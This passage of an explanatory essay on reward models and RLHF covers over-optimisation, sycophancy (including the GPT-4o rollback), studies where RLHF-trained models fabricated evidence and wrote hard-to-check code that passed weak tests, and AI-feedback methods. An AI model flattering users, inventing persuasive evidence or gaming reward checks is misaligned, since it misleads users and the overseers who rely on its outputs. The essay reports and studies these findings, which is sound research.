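One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-16 stays close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the reward model scores only fairly ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning can move the chatbot much further, towards answers that no benchmark includes. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models had similar benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily when researchers trained a chatbot on either, but with one of them the chatbot's actual performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward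 model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer length much more stable.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and the effect is stronger for answers the policy already writes often. Many scoring errors therefore hardly matter. If a bad answer gets a score that is too high but still below average, the policy will generally still move away from it. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least early on.

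Some errors help training. If a chatbot often writes a passable answer and rarely an excellent one, an accurate reward can keep it favoring the passable one for a long time. A reward model that scores the passable answer too low would let the chatbot improve again. Ordinary accuracy counts all errors as equally bad. Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified policy with a single prompt, then designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. In experiments, these measures usually predicted the trained chatbot's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

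Testing a reward model on the task it will be used for also helps. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models, each used to train the same chatbot. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the resulting chatbots' quality, while scores on a cultural knowledge benchmark explained over 60%. For now, the only dependable way to tell how well a reward model works in training is to train a chatbot with it.

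### ChatGPT's goblins

A reward can also have side effects that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed the increase because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked to include the two words in a check of its verbal habits.

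The numbers didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became even more common. OpenAI then found that most of them appeared in responses to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which a prompt described as playful and wise. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

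The prompt explained part of this, but the training reward for the Nerdy personality also contributed. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human preferences, a model's judgement or something else, so the case can't be blamed on annotators, but it does show that a small, consistent bias in a reward can change how a model writes.

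The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers made this worse, because some rewarded answers that mentioned goblins went into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

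A KL penalty would probably do little to stop a habit like this, since an occasional odd word hardly changes the model's overall output. Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but if a reward slightly favoured overconfident phrasing, searching for a single word would not reveal it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

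## When approval and accuracy come apart

An annotator can see at a glance whether an answer is long, fluent or friendly, but has to look things up to find out whether it is true. When time is short, annotators give more weight to surface features, and training then makes the chatbot's answers longer, more fluent and friendlier, whether or not they are right. This is a case of over-optimisation in which the flaw in the reward comes from the annotators.

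Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different mistakes lowered an answer's rating. Crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers, most of them written by four language models, while a separate group rated the same answers from one to five by whatever standard they chose. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Misrepresenting the material in the prompt lowered it much less, and so did factual errors, perhaps because people miss so many of them.

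### Length and confidence

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so preferring them can be reasonable. In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But a chatbot can also write longer answers without adding anything useful. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that a chatbot trained on a reward model that had learned from Stack Exchange upvotes produced lengthy answers of lower quality. Length is easy to count, and Lambert considers wordiness easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

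A confident tone is harder to correct for, because it is appropriate when the answer is right. Hosking and colleagues tested its effect by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone the model was asked for | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
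|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they hoped to find, so their error counts aren't neutral, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that to explain.

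More assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The early evidence linking it to human feedback comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a statistical model to find which features of an answer predicted crowdworkers' choices in the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's first assistant. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. The crowdworkers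 also tended to prefer truthful answers, so a sycophantic answer had an advantage mainly when the two answers were otherwise equal.

A feature can be among the best predictors of people's choices and still have a small effect if no feature predicts those choices well. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked again at Anthropic's data, and also at votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophantic.

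In all three datasets, the chosen and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. The gap for such claims was only 3 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment the rejected answer was slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one.

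Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators teach chatbots to flatter. That fits the labels, but they didn't train a model on them, and training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong habit in the chatbot. If two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, a 59% preference would give the agreeable one a lead of about 0.36 points in the Bradley–Terry model. With the penalty for drift set at 0.05, as in RewardBench 2, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by more than a thousand. That probably overstates the effect, because some of the agreeable answers surely won for other reasons.

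### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading it all would take about 15 minutes. In the other task, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could write and run their own tests.

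The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgements. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The team trained the reading model once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, it used no reward model and instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which it chose to imitate the simple tests people had written in a pilot study.

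| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that people judged correct, rose in all three cases, while actual correctness barely changed. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more, so they weren't putting in less effort.

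In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was more convincing after. One argument included made-up statistics, and the person checking it cited them as a reason to agree. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, which was hard to check by reading. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a person wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one.

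Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model answering the questions saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, which made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never saw the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

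They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. This time they gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full story and had the chatbot reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

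Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check it. The second argument has some force because some real raters get very little time. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the chatbot, and their paper presented its set-up as standard without mentioning either restriction.

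The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but the reading results are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is less in doubt. About 30% of its problem descriptions were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from tests, not annotators' choices, so the result is evidence about a weak automatic check.

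Screened and motivated readers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers in the reading task even before any RLHF, so this result doesn't depend on the disputed training. A reward model trained on judgements like theirs would learn from many mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert quotes, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

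The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The thumbs data probably contributed, but how much is unknown because OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

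Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company went with the positive signals from users over its testers' doubts, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

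The trial couldn't provide an independent check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' liking for agreement had distorted the training, it would also have inflated the trial's results. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can immediately rate a chatbot's response to a business plan, but won't know for months whether any praise was deserved.

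User ratings are attractive because they are plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have collected 500,000 ratings a week and, in just over two weeks, passed the million or so human comparisons that Meta gathered for Llama 2. These ratings also come from people asking their own questions, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the person giving the rating is the one the chatbot has flattered, and more ratings don't remove that bias. Lambert also discusses implicit feedback, such as a user asking for another answer, closing the tab or sending an angry message. This feedback would be even more plentiful, but a flattered user has little reason to do any of these things.

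### Training a chatbot to be warm

Training a chatbot to be warm may also make it agree too readily. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies.

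The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and almost 12 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

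Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations. When they fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but correcting for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points. Apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on a standard test of broad knowledge, the warm models did about as well as the originals on that test and on school maths, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

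This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no annotators or reward model. It shows that a warmer style can reduce accuracy even when nobody rewards wrong answers. This may be because people tend to avoid contradicting each other when they are being kind, and the models learned both habits from human writing. RLHF that favours warmth could have the same side effect, but the study didn't test that.

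A developer may not need to make a chatbot warm all the time. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tests this idea on 11 datasets. It compares instructions to be warm in every answer with instructions to save warmth for emotional content, to put accuracy first, or to be warm while guarding against sycophancy. It also fine-tunes models on neutral, warm and adaptive versions of the same conversations. These comparisons separate the effect of warmth itself from the effect of applying it indiscriminately, which Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment didn't do. For the nervous speaker, whose question is mostly emotional, constant and selective warmth hardly differ. When someone is frightened about a drug interaction, a chatbot can respond kindly to the fear and still be blunt about the dose.

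### What reduces the bias

The cheapest remedy is to give annotators better instructions. OpenAI's Project Lily guides, for example, tell contractors to mark flattery down. Hosking and colleagues found some support for this. People who had gone through a checklist of errors gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely than other people's ratings did. But a checklist can't help with errors that people don't notice, and crowdworkers using one still missed most of the mistakes in authoritative answers.

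Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how instructions affect a model judge. They had Claude write grading criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Some criteria openly rewarded agreement, such as the one for social harmony, which favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on these criteria, and on opposite ones that played down the same values.

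After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference was 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing when training ended. It went in the same direction for all 20 values, so the wording of instructions matters. But a model trained with a neutral judge wrongly agreed 37.9% of the time, so the opposite criteria lowered the rate by only about one point. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

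Another proposal is to have a stranger judge the answers instead of the person who wrote the prompt. The comparison between datasets gives this only mixed support. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, and they strongly preferred agreement when they were wrong about morals or relationships. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies in their own conversations, but they only slightly preferred agreement on such claims. The datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether using strangers would help. A proper test would have the prompt writer and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers.

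Developers can also train models against sycophancy and test for it directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that it doesn't favour agreement when the user should be corrected. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Neither of its two accounts of the episode includes a measured rate of sycophancy before or after the rollback.

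The best recent comparison covers 14 models, all older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each model 3,298 messages designed to tempt it into wrongly agreeing with a made-up user. The models did so between 0.2% and 47.9% of the time, with Claude models among those near zero. Developers can evidently train a chatbot to avoid nearly all wrongful agreement on a test like this, but they don't publish enough about their training to show which method works. On average, the models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

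Sycophancy also depends on what a chatbot knows about the user. Many assistants now add a profile or earlier conversations to each request, and OpenAI noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A developer that tests a chatbot only without a profile could therefore badly underestimate how often the chatbot wrongly agrees with regular users.

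## Whether annotators limit quality: more labels, better labels and AI feedback

Annotators could limit a chatbot's quality in three ways. The developer may have too few labels. It may have plenty of labels, but too many of them may be wrong. Or the tasks may be so hard that even careful annotators can't tell which answer is better.

An experiment could show whether a chatbot is held back by too few labels, poor labels or tasks too hard for the annotators. If labels are scarce, collecting more of the same kind should improve the chatbot. If labels are poor, replacing them with the same number of more careful ones should improve it, while adding more careless ones should do little. If the tasks are too hard, the annotators' choices should often be wrong when checked against known answers, even when they have plenty of time and the majority choice is used. Training can also stall because the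 chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model, in which case new labels help only if they fix the reward model.

### Adding more data

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF keeps improving models as developers put more resources into it, as pretraining does. They trained more than 20 models on a mixture of chat, maths and code, with reward models and policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

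More data did help the reward model. The team took about 11,000 maths questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. For the same number of labelled solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. But these labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two answers an annotator preferred. A variety of questions may be just as valuable when annotators compare answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

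Training the policy on more prompts helped less. The team had over 200,000 prompts, but scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off while the reward kept climbing. Sampling more answers to each prompt helped mainly up to about four. A larger reward model helped modestly. With four answers per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five standard tests before RLHF, 52.3 after training with a reward model of its own size, and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter reward model.

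On a test of general chat quality, though, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted the noise in its preference data. If they are right, the problem was label quality, and more labels of the same quality would have fixed it only slowly.

Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain still shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the smaller reward model's size is probably not the only cause. Larger models usually start from higher scores and have less left to gain, which may be part of the explanation.

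Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance reported a similar result in March 2025 in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added about five million prompts to an existing set of one million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Their reward system compared the chatbot's answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The chatbot scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking. The hacking tended to be worse in answers with higher scores.

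The team got better results by keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and by training first on code and maths, where the reward was harder to exploit. Together these changes beat training on the original million prompts by 1.1 points on one of the team's own test sets. Shen and colleagues also mention that their RLHF was only about as good as sampling five answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

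Neither study shows what would happen if a developer doubled its number of annotators. Shen and colleagues added prompts, and a reward model scores the answers without further human work. Both studies also predate current models, whose reward models and training methods may have overcome these plateaus. They do establish that a reward model can stop providing a useful training signal long before a developer runs out of prompts.

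Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, come closer to testing the effect of the number of labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Using an early version with 16 million pairs, they compared raw data with data they had checked and filtered. Adding 12 million raw pairs did not improve the reward model over one trained on their small starting set, but with filtered pairs, scores kept rising as the data grew. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best open reward model of the time, which had 70 billion parameters. Careful selection mattered more than quantity here, much as LIMA had suggested for example answers.

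The team also took pairs it had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained on those too. Scores improved again, so many of the discarded labels must have been the wrong way round. The team used the human-labelled pairs in the first stage of its process and the 12 million raw pairs in the second, so the result is largely evidence of poor labelling by models rather than by human annotators.

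### Labelling more carefully

The same project includes the most direct public test of whether better annotation improves a reward model. The Skywork team had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs in three different ways, then added each set to the same starting data. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also got a language model's notes on each pair, which covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge that pair. Under the full protocol, annotators also had search engines and AI tools, and the gain was 3.2 points.

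Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.1 may come mostly from the pairs themselves. The 3.2 is too large to explain that way. A Google rater with 15 minutes to read and check two long answers was probably working in conditions closer to the first than the last.

Under the full protocol, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine, and they had a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult leading chatbots and specialised maths or coding models, but they couldn't simply adopt a model's verdict. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, they used AI openly, and the team still counts their labels as human.

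AI did much worse without people. In a related test, filtering the data with language models raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The team suggests that its AI judges may not have been good enough. The paper is from July 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may well be smaller now.

This is good evidence that poor labels hold reward models back. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a reward model's benchmark scores only loosely predict the quality of a chatbot trained with it. A full comparison would also count hours, since an annotator who looks everything up labels fewer pairs. If checking makes each label take five times as long, the developer has to weigh one careful label against five quick ones.

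### How a model can replace the annotator

With AI feedback, the developer shows a language model a prompt and two answers and records which answer the model picks. The rest of the training can stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that the AI judge does. How well it works depends on how closely the two probabilities match and on how training affects the remaining difference.

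Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the idea at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles. The training went like this:

1. The team took a model that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
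2. The team asked the model to criticise its own answer in light of a principle. It pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. It then had to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time.
4. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
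5. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provoking prompt. Another model read both and chose between them according to a principle, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be likelier to give.
6. A reward model trained on these choices, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

In the basic version, the label in step 5 was the judge's probability for each answer, so it showed how close the call was. This worked much better than recording only the winner.

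The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so human annotators still made about 43% of the choices.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human feedback. It also rarely gave evasive replies, a common fault of Anthropic's earlier assistant. But the comparison favored the new model, because the team told crowdworkers in these tests to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained their objections over equally harmless answers that dodged it. The rival model's labels were good data for the company's earlier goal, but the annotators who produced them had never been given that instruction and had often rewarded evasive answers.

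An advantage of AI feedback is that when the goal changes, the developer can rewrite a principle and rerun the judge over a weekend, instead of negotiating a new annotation contract and waiting six weeks. However, over-optimisation can still occur. With too much training, the model scolded users or gave them stock reassurance, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels against human labels

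Bai, Kadavath and colleagues changed several things at once. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Using OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations, they trained one set of models with the human labels and another with labels from a large PaLM 2 model. PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

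When people then compared summaries from the finished models, they preferred the model trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two models directly, neither had a statistically significant lead. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, raters called 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

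The team combined cheap AI labels with human ones and found no improvement over human labels alone. This suggests that a shortage of labels was not the main limit, though the team thinks other ways of combining them might work.

Label quality also mattered less than one might expect. The large judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of summary pairs, and a much smaller one on only 63%. Yet the model trained with the small judge beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the large one. This would make sense if many of the small judge's errors were close to random, since random errors don't change which answer scores higher on average. In another test, more accurate AI labels produced a significantly better model, but Lee and colleagues compared only two models and drew no firm conclusion.

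They also point out that 78% is at least as high as the 73% to 77% agreement among the human annotators. That comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. On helpfulness, where they didn't apply that filter, the best agreement was 69%.

So a 2023 model could stand in for the ordinary paid annotators of 2020 to 2022 on tasks where most people can judge the answer by reading it. The study doesn't compare AI with experts. Lee and colleagues say that carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

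### Where the judge got its judgement

The PaLM 2 judge had gone through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning. Its success suggests that a model can learn roughly what people like from pretraining and examples, without a large set of human comparisons.

Most AI judges have depended on more human input than that. In the basic version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a pretrained model guided by a few examples the researchers wrote. A second version, in which the judge reasoned before choosing, used a model already trained with RLHF. The model that wrote and revised the first answers had also been trained this way. Developers who use a commercial chatbot as a judge, as Olmo 3's developers did, rely on whatever human feedback the chatbot's maker bought.

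In that case, AI feedback reuses annotators' work more than it replaces it. The choices a few thousand people made for one company can shape chatbots at dozens of others. If those people tended to trust a confident tone, the judge model may favor it too, across millions of pairs. The model can also draw on far more text about, for example, drug doses than any annotator has read. Developers would need independently checked answers to find out whether the inherited bias or the wider knowledge matters more for a given task.

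### Asking people only about the hard cases

A developer can also let a model label most comparisons and send the rest to people. The results depend on choosing the right comparisons to send. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier version of this hybrid routing that Miranda and colleagues described in 2025.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which AI labels people should check. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and the reward model trains on those labels. Most comparisons follow a pattern that the reward model can learn, so if it still disagrees with a label after training, or barely agrees, GPT-4o may have made a mistake. The method sends some of these comparisons to annotators and automatically flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. It then counts each human label several times,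 drops the doubtful AI labels, trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

The method used human labels for roughly 10,000 comparisons in Anthropic's data (6%) and roughly 6,500 in OpenAI's Reddit data (7%). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on each version of the data by direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each chatbot's answers to those of a supervised baseline.

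| Labels used in training | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as annotators gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main result is that targeted human labels did better than a full set of human labels, with about a fifteenth of the annotation. That result needs a caveat, as the last row of the table shows. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on every human label in each dataset, then flipped the labels it disagreed with (25% in Anthropic's data and 20% in OpenAI's). They treated the corrected set as the truth, and when their method called for a human label, it looked one up in that set.

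No annotator took part, and a real one would make mistakes that the corrected labels don't contain, perhaps especially on the hard pairs the method picks out. Correcting the labels also required the complete set of human judgements, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The 6% is therefore a best case for a developer with exceptionally consistent annotators.

In the table, GPT-4o's labels alone did nearly as well as the annotators' original ones, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results. Correcting the human labels gained 4.7 points on Anthropic's conversations without adding comparisons, so the quality of those labels had been limiting the chatbot. The same correction gained only 0.8 points on Reddit summaries.

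Ding and colleagues apply routing to predicting what a particular person would prefer, which is a harder problem for an AI judge. A model may correctly predict what most people want from a maths tutor and still be wrong about a student who would rather get hints than answers. Their method uses several larger models to estimate where a small model's predictions about someone are likely to be wrong, and collects true labels for those cases. It can prioritise people whose preferences the small model predicts badly, or a group the developer considers especially important.

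With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between using only AI labels and using only true ones. The people were invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so this too tests the routing and not real annotators. Human input is probably hardest to replace for questions like these, since only the student knows which kind of help they prefer.

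### Questions that annotators get wrong

Routing a hard case to a person helps only if the person gets it right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues measured how often that happens. They assembled 3,957 questions with trustworthy answers from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers, who earned about $15 for an estimated hour of work. The questions resemble those that arise when overseeing AI: whether a claim is accurate, whether an agent's plan is unsafe, whether a model is being deceptive.

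Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the committee's. These committees were right 62.5% of the time without AI help, while Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time.

The committee and Sonnet often failed on different questions. Both were right on about half, only the committee on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%. A committee and a model also got more questions right between them than Sonnet and Google's Gemini did, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more. Human labels can therefore be worth buying even when they are less accurate than AI labels, as long as the mistakes differ.

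For a developer, the more worrying number is the 22% of questions that both the annotators and the model got wrong, because choosing between their labels can't produce a correct one. The study deliberately picked datasets on which models do badly, so this share would be much lower in everyday chat, and the results make AI look weaker next to people than it generally is. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and specialists might have answered many of these questions correctly.

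Nobody has the perfect judgement needed to reach 78.0%, either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, measures of confidence and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was more accurate. The unaided committee was right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, so sending those questions to people usually produced another wrong answer. This problem couldn't arise in the RLTHF experiment, because its "humans" were always right by definition.

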